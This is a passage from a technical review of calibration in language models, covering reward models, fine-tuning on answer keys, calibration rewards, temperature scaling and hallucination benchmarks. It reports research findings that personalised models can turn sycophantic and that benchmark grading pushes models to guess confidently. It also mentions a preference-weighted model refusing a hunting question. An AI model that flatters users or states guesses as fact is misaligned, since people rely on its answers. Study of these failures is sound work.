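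Fang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B on a dataset with split votes. Accuracy on RewardBench was 79.4% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, 78.7% for one with means and standard deviations, and 83.8% after adding labels from a DeepSeek model. Some of that gain probably comes from the stronger model's judgement rather than from fixing the scale. Either way, the gain required information about absolute quality, which comparisons lack.

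### Keeping preferences apart

Another approach is to reproduce raters' disagreement with several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) builds a set in which the share of models that score an answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it, and calls such a set calibrated. On four datasets, two to four reward models often matched the raters better than any single model that always picks the same answer from a given pair. Such a model is a weak baseline, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model already predicts a percentage.

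The advantage comes later, when a developer trains a separate language model on each reward and samples from them in proportion. In the example of the two replies, this would produce the committed reply 55% of the time instead of 88%. The same rate would apply in medical advice, because nothing ties a reward model to a particular use. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same votes, so the reward models need not correspond to real groups of people.

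Personalised reward models account for differences between users. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes several that represent users' preferences with a small number of underlying factors. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single reward model can infer a new user's preferences from a few examples in its input.

Reward models have so far had modest success in predicting individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs an answer that meets a particular user's stated needs with one that ignores them. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right answer at most 75.9% of the time in any subject area. Five reward models fine-tuned for the task, most of them personalised, scored between 49% and 68%, where guessing gives 50%. Ma and colleagues left the user's profile out of the main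 test because standard reward models did worse with it, so the scores partly reflect how far personal preferences overlap with general ones.

A developer can let the user state preferences instead of inferring them. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to train one reward model per objective and give the language model a set of weights along with the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights into words, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trained Llama-2-7B to maximise the sum of the rewards under those weights.

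One test prompt was a question about which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed some. With equal weights, it added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. The network's parameters were the same for all three replies.

The choice of training examples again mattered. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed ways of sampling the weights. Sampling mostly balanced weights worked best for harmlessness against helpfulness and worst for humour against helpfulness. Their own method keeps shifting training towards the weights the model currently handles worst. It took 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training eleven separate models. A model trained on one pair of objectives also responded to weights for the other pair, so it had apparently learned to follow stated weights in general. On that other pair,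 it covered four to five times the range achieved by prompting the base model.

### Adapting to taste is not calibration

All these methods adapt a model to what people like. In Ma and colleagues' test, human checkers rated the preferred answers at least 4.9 out of 5 for factual accuracy and the rejected ones at least 4.5. A reward model could therefore get a perfect score without any information about which answers are true. Lee and colleagues trained for harmlessness, helpfulness, humour, good summaries and faithfulness to the source text. None of these objectives rewards a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy.

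Adapting answers to the user can make them less accurate. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), Sun, Zhan and colleagues had small language models act as learners and ask larger models about facts the learners didn't know. The learners' final accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the larger model also received a user's history. In a separate test, factual accuracy fell further as the model received more of the history. This personalisation came from text added to the prompt, not from preference training, but *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns of a similar risk in context-dependent alignment generally, where the mechanisms that make a model sensitive to its users can also make it sycophantic.

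The two-reply example has the same gap. Once the prompt makes the use clear, the model hedges 99.98% of its medical replies. Suppose it is right on 98% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones. It would still hedge nearly all its answers to both, so the hedge wouldn't help a patient tell a reliable answer from a doubtful one.

Difficulty is also context, and it is often visible in the question. If 90% of medical raters preferred the committed reply on easy questions and 20% did on hard ones, the same training would make the model commit on the easy questions and hedge on the hard ones. This would be useful, but it requires raters whose preferences track correctness, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in authoritative answers. The model's hedging would also be close to a yes-or-no signal. At β = 0.1, the model would switch from hedging to committing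 near the difficulty at which raters are evenly split, regardless of its accuracy there.

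## Retraining on right and wrong answers

Developers who have an answer key don't need raters to recognise errors. If preference training has left a model overconfident, they can train it further on whether its answers are right. This supplies information that preferences lack, but an answer key covers a limited set of questions, and users will ask others.

### Fine-tuning on 3,000 questions

Xiao and colleagues, who attribute overconfidence on factual questions to preference collapse, tried a simple form of this on four finished models. They fine-tuned each on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), using log loss on the letter of the correct option. They call the method calibration-aware fine-tuning, although adding an explicit calibration term made little difference. Log loss heavily penalises a model that puts 99%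 on a wrong letter, so this training restores the incentive that plausibly calibrated the base model.

They then tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same three collections and on 2,000 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, which the models had not trained on. For comparison, they applied temperature scaling to the original models. The table shows ECE.

| Model | Same collections: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
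|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On the familiar collections, fine-tuning beat temperature scaling for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did as well as fine-tuning for Llama and better for Vicuna, but it barely helped Olmo2.

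Even the Olmo2 result is fragile. When Xiao and colleagues recomputed ECE on ARC-Challenge with 14 bins instead of 10, the score for temperature scaling fell from 0.116 to 0.027, below the 0.057 for fine-tuning. Changing the bins alone would rarely cause so large a drop, so something else may have differed between the two calculations.

The fine-tuning did little harm elsewhere. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points on the familiar datasets and by 2 to 9 points on ARC-Challenge. When GPT-4 compared answers to general requests, it chose the retrained model's answer over the original's 46% to 62% of the time. A developer can apparently repair much of the miscalibration without losing the benefits of preference training.

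Xiao and colleagues say that RLHF aligned Vicuna, but they mention only fine-tuning on user-shared conversations when describing its training. Its overconfidence may therefore have little to do with preference-based training.

### Can a model be too accurate to calibrate?

In a second version of the method, the models also learned to predict the text of the questions. Three of the models improved their accuracy on the familiar collections from a little over 60% to between 83% and 85%, but calibration was worse than after the simpler fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a theory that there is a highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Up to that limit, a model is in the calibratable regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but beyond it lies the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error is unavoidable.

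The claim about the non-calibratable regime is true by definition. If a model above the boundary had an ECE of zero, the boundary would be higher. This makes the theory hard to use, because a developer can't compute the boundary in advance. Xiao and colleagues leave open how to find it for a given network.

It is also unclear why the boundary should lie below the best accuracy the network can reach. If a model is right on 83% of questions and its confidence in every option it chooses is set to 83%, its ECE is zero and its accuracy is unchanged. The same adjustment works at any accuracy above chance, provided the network can represent it, although it doesn't always work for a stricter version of ECE that checks each answer letter separately. The experiments are therefore better evidence about one way of training than about a limit on accurate models.

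To control calibration in the second version, Xiao and colleagues added a penalty to the loss. They repeatedly sorted the training questions into bins by confidence, computed the accuracy in each bin, and pulled the model's confidence towards it. This is what the penalty did on the familiar collections:

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty | ECE, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty | ECE, with penalty |
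|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 89.6% | 0.088 | 83.4% | 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B | 83.2% | 0.122 | 60.2% | 0.047 |
| Olmo2-7B | 88.5% | 0.100 | 85.1% | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.9% | 0.098 | 83.0% | 0.098 |

The penalty lowered every model's accuracy and clearly improved calibration only for Vicuna, whose accuracy fell by 23 points. A penalty less than half as strong raised ECE for all four models. One nearly twice as strong brought ECE below 0.04 for three of them, but their accuracy fell below 50%.

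Training on 3,000 questions without the penalty raised every model's accuracy by more than 25 points, which is surprising. Models trained with the penalty did no better on ARC-Challenge than after the simpler fine-tuning, so they had probably not learned much science. Close similarities between the training and test questions might explain the accuracy gain.

### A less favourable rerun

Several of the same researchers later got much weaker results from the simpler method. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four models on a similar mix of questions that included ARC-Challenge. After fine-tuning on questions from this mix, every model had an ECE of about 0.24. Temperature scaling brought it down to between 0.022 and 0.059.

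For Llama, temperature scaling reached an ECE of 0.022 in the rerun but only 0.113 in the original study, so some of fine-tuning's original advantage may reflect a poorly chosen temperature. Fine-tuning also seems to have changed the models more in the rerun, where it raised Vicuna's accuracy by about 12 points instead of 1. It can give the same model an ECE of 0.024 or 0.24, so its results evidently depend heavily on its settings.

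Jin and colleagues propose a replacement based on bilevel optimisation, in which one training problem sits inside another. The inner problem fits the model's weights to labelled answers with log loss. The outer problem adjusts a scale and a shift for each token within that loss to spread out the model's probabilities on held-out questions. This is meant to remove the need for a separate temperature for each subject.

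Spreading out the probabilities doesn't require labels, but the method doesn't indicate when to stop. As the spreading continues, an overconfident model becomes better calibrated and then underconfident. Jin and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest ECE, so labelled answers still determined how far the spreading went.

Their main test trained the models on general instructions and then gave them the multiple-choice questions.

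| Model | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Bilevel training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Bilevel training improved calibration for every model, while temperature scaling worsened it for two. But bilevel training also lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. When the training questions came from the same collections as the test, temperature scaling worked better for all four models. Changing the weights seems most useful when a developer has no labelled questions from the setting where the model will be used.

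### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can also use truth labels, but a reward that only counts correct answers tends to leave a model overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence after each answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. In its reward, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence.

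| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If a model's chance of being right is p and it states that chance as q, its average reward is p² − (p − q)². This is highest when q equals p, so exaggerating its confidence lowers the model's average reward. The preference-based fixes PPO-M and PPO-C lack this property.

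The first term, p², rewards accuracy. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

Some proper scoring rules still have this problem. If log loss replaces the Brier penalty, a model that gives its best answer and honestly reports a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. The same is true whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted reward works with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are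 bounded, but log loss has unbounded penalties.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts to be sure of its answer. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

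| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other collections: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. The classifier, a second language model trained with log loss to predict whether the first one's answers were right, reduced the error almost as much. Most of the improvement on HotpotQA therefore comes from having truth labels and a proper scoring rule, and reinforcement learning adds a little.

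An ECE of 0.03 also makes the model look better at telling right answers from wrong ones than it is. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, only about a tenth lower than the 0.235 it would have scored by stating 62% confidence for every answer.

The new reward improved calibration more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues added that prompt to the model trained only for correctness, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09.

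On the other collections, RLCR had an ECE of 0.21, which is less than half that of ordinary reinforcement learning but still large. A version trained on maths had an ECE of 0.10 on maths and 0.25 elsewhere. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that error outside the training domain is often high in absolute terms. They also found that the model could be confident in contradictory answers to the same question, with confidences adding up to more than 100%.

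The experiment started with a base model, so it shows that reinforcement learning can teach calibration, but not that RLCR can repair a model's calibration after preference training.

### One objective or two?

In theory, RLCR's reward creates no conflict between accuracy and calibration, because the most accurate answer with a calibrated confidence gets the highest score. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that the two goals still conflict during training. Making right answers more probable tends to raise confidence, but an overconfident model needs to lower it.

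The paper offers a proof that the two directions conflict, but the short version treats accuracy as fixed when deriving how to reduce calibration error. An overconfident model can also reduce that error by getting more answers right. The argument is most convincing when the same token probabilities determine both the answer and the confidence, and weaker for stated confidence, which a model can change without changing its answer.

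The proposed remedy, DCPO, rewards two parts of a response separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness. It rewards the tokens that state the confidence for being close to a target, which combines the outcome of the current attempt with the success rate across eight attempts at the same problem. The success rate is a steadier signal than a single outcome.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* compares the methods on five sets of maths problems, using Qwen3-8B. On average, DCPO got 60.8% right with an ECE of 0.128, and RLCR got 56.5% right with an ECE of 0.139, so they differ almost entirely in accuracy. Ordinary GRPO got 60.4% right, but only 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, so much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may come from asking for a confidence at all. The loss looks more real on code, where RLCR averaged 48.2% on three tests,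 against 51.4% for GRPO and 51.5% for DCPO.

Combining DCPO's two rewards into one lowered its accuracy to 57.3% and doubled its ECE to 0.258. RLCR also uses a single combined reward and had a much lower ECE, so combining the rewards can't be the whole problem. The form of the calibration reward probably matters too. DCPO penalises the absolute distance from the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule for single outcomes. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time but can't tell which attempts succeed, and the target is the average of that success rate and the attempt's outcome, then the target is 85% after a success and 35% after a failure. The model's expected reward is highest if it always states 85%.

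In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) keep a single objective but aim only to rank right attempts above wrong ones in confidence. Their method, CAPO, measures confidence by the average log probability of a response's tokens. They show that GRPO's training step treats every pair of a right and a wrong attempt alike, regardless of which has more confidence or by how much. GRPO can therefore keep widening the gap where the right attempt already has more confidence, while neglecting confident errors.

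CAPO gives more weight to pairs in which the wrong attempt leads the right one. At the setting used for the larger of the two models, a pair in which the wrong attempt leads by 0.5 gets 2.7 times the weight of one in which the right attempt leads by 0.5. On problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition, the chance that a right attempt had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.54 with GRPO to 0.79 with CAPO. Accuracy was similar or better.

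This figure compares attempts at the same problem, so it helps in choosing among several solutions. When Wang and colleagues used confidence this way, accuracy on two years of AIME problems rose from 33.3% with GRPO to 38.3% with CAPO. The figure doesn't measure whether the model is less confident on problems that are too hard for it, and the confidence score isn't a percentage that users could compare with accuracy. CAPO therefore shows that accuracy and ranking can improve together, but not that the model is calibrated.

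Truth labels can improve ranking without improving calibration. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had six models attempt maths problems, then fine-tuned them on their correct solutions and on "yes" or "no" labels for whether each attempt was right. After fine-tuning, AUROC rose for all six, but ECE fell for only three. For Qwen3-1.7B, ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.297. The smallest Llama model solved about 3% of the problems and still had an ECE of 0.871, so it must have been highly confident in most of its wrong answers.

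One possible reason is that Yeom and colleagues collect the attempts before each round of training, so the labels describe attempts by an earlier version of the model. In RLCR, the model learns from its current attempts. When *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* tested DCPO without learning from current attempts, ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223 and accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

### What a model learns about its own accuracy

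A model could learn to predict its own accuracy by remembering which kinds of question it tends to get right, or by using some internal sign of doubt that works on any question. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish between the two.

Researchers trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models were tested on topics left out of the training. On those topics, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

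Part of this increase may come from a change in how the researchers measured confidence. They asked the models for a percentage before training, but afterwards used a small added layer to compute a number from each model's internal activations. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee calibration. The training left each model unable to answer questions, so a developer would still need the original model for that.

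Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with the consistency of each model's answers. They define consistency as

1 − entropy of the probabilities over the options ÷ log(number of options)

The measure is 0 when all the options are equally probable and 1 when the model always chooses the same one. It does not depend on which option is correct.

On unfamiliar medical topics, the Qwen3.5-9B model's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test used multiplication by single-digit numbers, which is close to the sums and harder multiplications in the training data. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

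The same pattern appeared for individual questions. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency. Early in training, models learned to use consistency, and this carried over to other subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and that ability carried over only to questions similar to those they had seen.

Consistency is a sensible guide to accuracy, because a competent model usually answers consistently when it has learned the right answer. It fails as a guide when the model has firmly learned something false. Suppose a model gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each on two questions, and the 97% option is correct only on the first. Its accuracy, as Yax and colleagues measure it, is 97% on the first question and 1% on the second, but its consistency is 0.88 on both. Any confidence based on consistency alone will be the same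 for both answers.

Many medical questions that Qwen3.5-9B had almost no chance of answering correctly received high confidence, because the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Its predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its real accuracy was often lower. Sampling more answers wouldn't expose these errors, since the samples would agree.

The experiment covers only factual questions that small models answered without reasoning. A model that works through a problem may find a contradiction that its first answer didn't reveal. RLCR's AUROC of 0.68 on unfamiliar datasets shows that some ability to recognise errors carries over, but Damani and colleagues did not test whether that ability comes from anything more than consistency.

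### How far the labels reach

Training with truth labels and a proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate confidence, which better judges could not do. Training on 3,000 labelled questions may be enough to correct much of the overconfidence on similar questions. However, the method requires answers that someone can check, which rules out many of the requests that preference training handles.

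The correction also depends on the mix of training questions. Suppose a model's very consistent answers are right 90% of the time in training, and it learns to state 90% confidence for them. In a new subject where it has learned a common misconception, equally consistent answers might be right only 60% of the time. The model would then be overconfident by 30 percentage points, even though its estimate was accurate for the training questions. To state 60%, it would have to identify the new subject and estimate its accuracy there, which it can learn to do only from labelled answers in that subject.

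## What a deployment context changes

Calibrating a model for a context can mean two adjustments. One adjusts the model's confidence to match how often it is right in that context, which requires labelled answers. The other changes the answering threshold, the confidence below which the model abstains, and depends on how harmful a mistake would be. For example, a bank and a games company could agree that an answer has an 80% chance of being right and still disagree about whether to show it to a customer.

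### The same confidence in two uses

Suppose a company uses one model to answer questions about its products and about tax. When the model gives 80% confidence, it is right 95% of the time on products and 65% of the time on tax. It is perfectly calibrated on an even mix of the two, but 15 points underconfident on products and 15 points overconfident on tax.

A formula that receives only the confidence can't correct it for both product and tax answers, because it maps every 80% to the same number. Lowering it to 65% corrects the confidence on tax answers but leaves it 30 points too low on product answers. Whatever number the formula returns, the two gaps add up to at least 30 points. A formula that also receives the use can return 95% for products and 65% for tax. On these answers, that lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.138 and raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73, because confidence is now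 higher for the answers that are more likely to be correct.

Calibration on the mixture is also easily lost when the proportions change. If tax questions grow from half to four fifths of the traffic, accuracy on answers given with 80% confidence falls to 71%, even though the model and its accuracy on each subject haven't changed.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, found this kind of cancellation in Laya, a small model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Its ECE on 1,065 synthetic questions was 0.073, which looks acceptable. But it was overconfident on questions with 12 options, where its confidence averaged 95% and it was right 72% of the time, and underconfident on questions with three to five options, where its confidence averaged 63% and it was right 69% of the time. When Khan and Misri computed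 ECE separately for four groups of questions, the average was 0.143.

These figures show how a pooled score can hide large errors in opposite directions. They can't be used to judge how well assistants are calibrated, because Laya is not a chatbot trained on preferences and another language model wrote and labelled the test questions.

### How much confidence is enough

The threshold follows from the stakes. With one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of c points for a wrong answer, a model with a chance p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average by answering. This is more than zero when

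p > c ÷ (1 + c)

The table applies the rule to an answer with a calibrated confidence of 80%.

| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | Abstain |

Abstaining often has a downside too, such as taking up the time of the person who takes over. If abstaining loses *a* points, the threshold becomes (*c* − *a*) ÷ (1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 and a half-point deduction for a referral, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%.

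Changing the threshold requires no labelled answers or changes to the model's weights. The same model can therefore answer freely in one product and cautiously in another, as long as the software around it receives a usable confidence estimate. This also weakens the argument's fourth premise, that training fixes the result in the weights.

However, the rule gives good decisions only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy in that use. With a penalty of 3, the company's model answers tax questions because it is 80% confident, but it is right only 65% of the time, so it loses 0.4 points per answer on average. With a penalty of 9, it withholds its product answers, which would have earned 0.5 points each on average.

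### Tests that reward guessing

A model that replies only with an answer or "I don't know" has a built-in confidence threshold for answering, and its users can't see how confident it is. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks push this threshold down to zero. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", any guess with some chance of being right, even a 1-in-365 guess at someone's birthday, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

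Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give "I don't know" no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

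"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that test instructions state a confidence target and the matching penalty for errors. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, but its formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.) Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error does in real use, but the paper describes this as impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. An arbitrary target still makes the grading fair if the model receives it in advance. The paper recommends adding confidence targets to established tests such as SWE-bench, where models repair software, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

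The proposal includes a measure called behavioural calibration. A model is behaviourally calibrated if, for every stated target, it answers exactly the questions where its chance of being right exceeds that target. Testers can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number or deciding which differently worded answers mean the same thing.

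Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and do not test their argument by training models under different grading rules. The argument also explains guessing better than miscalibration, since right-or-wrong grading ignores any confidence the model reports. Guesses cause harm when the model states them without expressing doubt, because people tend to rely on such statements.

### How often leading models guess

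Built-in thresholds appear to differ widely. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

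Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The settings may matter as well as the model, because the 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon was at high effort, and Artificial Analysis now lists it at 4% with medium effort.

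These rates don't measure calibration, because their calculation doesn't use the model's confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 95% confident on 60 questions and 30% confident on 40. If it answers everything, it gets 69 right and 31 wrong, so its rate is 100%. If it abstains below 50% confidence, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong, so its rate is 7%. Only the threshold for answering has changed. The rate would also stay at 7% if the model claimed to be 100% sure of all 60 answers.

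The rate can even rise as a model improves. If a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it skipped, its rate doubles to 10 out of 20, or 50%, though it makes no new errors.

A high rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean many errors. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the firm's page, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is 57% of the questions it doesn't get right. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, but a model can achieve a low rate by abstaining on most of the questions it can't answer, no matter how many there are.

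The net score is a better guide to decisions, though it has its own fixed threshold. It deducts one point for an error, so answering raises the expected score only above 50% confidence. In the example with 100 questions, the version that abstains outscores the other by 54 to 38. When the test began, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

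At least one prominent overall ranking has since begun to give credit for abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues had hoped. According to Raschka, version 5.0 of the firm's Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low hallucination rate.

### Correcting confidence with a temperature

Developers and users can adjust confidence without retraining the model. Temperature scaling is the simplest method. For each of a set of labelled questions, someone records the model's raw scores (logits) for the possible answers. Dividing the scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities gives

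probability of answer k = exp(z_k ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z_j ÷ T)

where z_k is the raw score of answer k and the sum runs over all the answers. A search over values of T finds the one with the lowest log loss on the right answers, and the software then uses that T for every later question. Values above 1 soften the probabilities and values below 1 sharpen them. With T = 2, probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% become 69%, 21% and 10%.

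Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, which doesn't change which score is highest, so it can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. For questions with two options, it also can't change the ranking of questions by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. With three or more options, the ranking can change slightly because the scaled top probability depends on how the remaining probability is spread. For example, a question with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% starts below one with 62%, 19% and 19%, but ranks above it at T = 2, when their top probabilities are 55% and 47%. Any such change is a side effect, because the method adds no information about which answers are wrong.

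A single temperature can worsen calibration when different groups of questions need opposite corrections. Khan and Misri tried both a single temperature and a separate one for each group, testing the separate temperatures on questions not used to fit them.

| Correction | ECE, all questions together | ECE, average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0.143 |
| One temperature | 0.173 | 0.210 |
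| One temperature per group | 0.039 | 0.073 |

The best temperature was 4.2 for the 12-option questions and 0.75 for those with three to five options. The single temperature fitted to both groups was 2.4, which further lowered confidence on the questions with three to five options, the larger group, where it was already too low. The fitted value was presumably this high because log loss penalizes confident errors heavily, and the 12-option questions had many of them.

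Even a separate temperature for each group corrected confidence only roughly. Among questions with three to five options, Laya was 22 points underconfident in Japanese and 15 points overconfident in Arabic. Grouping by language as well would help, but each additional group needs its own labelled answers.

Temperature scaling needs few labelled questions. In Khan and Misri's tests, ten per group brought the average expected calibration error (ECE) down to 0.089. Platt scaling, which uses two adjustable numbers to fit an S-shaped curve from the old confidence to the new one, did better than temperature scaling from about 40 questions per group. With 320 per group, Platt scaling reached an average ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling.

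### Access and changing questions

These methods require different access to the model. Fitting a temperature requires the scores or probabilities of all the options, preferably unrounded. Khan and Misri had only probabilities rounded to four decimals, and their estimate of the temperature for the 12-option questions ranged from 2.2 to 4.2 depending on how they treated the zeros. Platt scaling requires only a confidence value for each answer and whether the answer was right, so it also works on stated confidence.

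Some commercial models' interfaces don't return token probabilities, which is why *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had to leave Claude, Doubao and GLM out of a comparison. Users of such models have to rely on stated confidence or on agreement between repeated answers.

A correction fitted to one set of questions may not suit another. Laya's developers supplied it with temperatures, including one that sharpened the probabilities for questions with many options. On Khan and Misri's questions, the probabilities for that group needed softening, so the built-in correction made the overconfidence worse.

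Their own corrections also worked less well on new material. When they fitted the temperatures on six of their seven question sets and tested on the seventh, the average ECE over groups was 0.099, compared with 0.073 when fitting and test questions came from the same sets. ECE rose on two of the seven sets. Separate temperatures helped 31 of 33 versions of the model when the test questions came from the same sets, but only 21 when they came from a new set. Xiao and colleagues' temperatures carried over to a new exam collection just as unevenly.

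Superficial changes to the text can worsen both accuracy and calibration. Putting the questions in capital letters lowered Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its average ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the normal text brought ECE back down to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalized text brought it down to 0.116. The old correction still helped in that case, but Khan and Misri also cite a Turkish decision model for which temperature scaling raised calibration error on new support questions from 0.027 to 0.045.

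### Cut-offs and deferral

Some users need a cut-off on the model's score rather than a calibrated percentage. The software acts on answers that score above the cut-off and passes other cases to a person or another system. Wu and colleagues built software of this kind to find accounts that break the rules of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. They compared their model, SIRF, with a version that lacked its extra training on the platform's policies. They measured how many of the risky accounts each model could catch if 95% of the accounts it flagged had to be risky.

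| Model | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | Risky accounts caught, before and after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without policy training | 0.128 | 0.038 | 56.2% |
| SIRF | 0.176 | 0.029 | 71.3% |

SIRF was worse calibrated but much more useful, because it made fewer mistakes among its highest scores. Platt scaling cut ECE by a factor of 3 to 6 but did not change the number of accounts caught. It changes the scores without reordering them, so a cut-off at the corresponding new score selects the same accounts.

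For a single decision, a deployer can therefore change the cut-off instead of correcting the confidence. Khan and Misri compared the two approaches by looking for cut-offs that would keep errors at 10% of the answers given.

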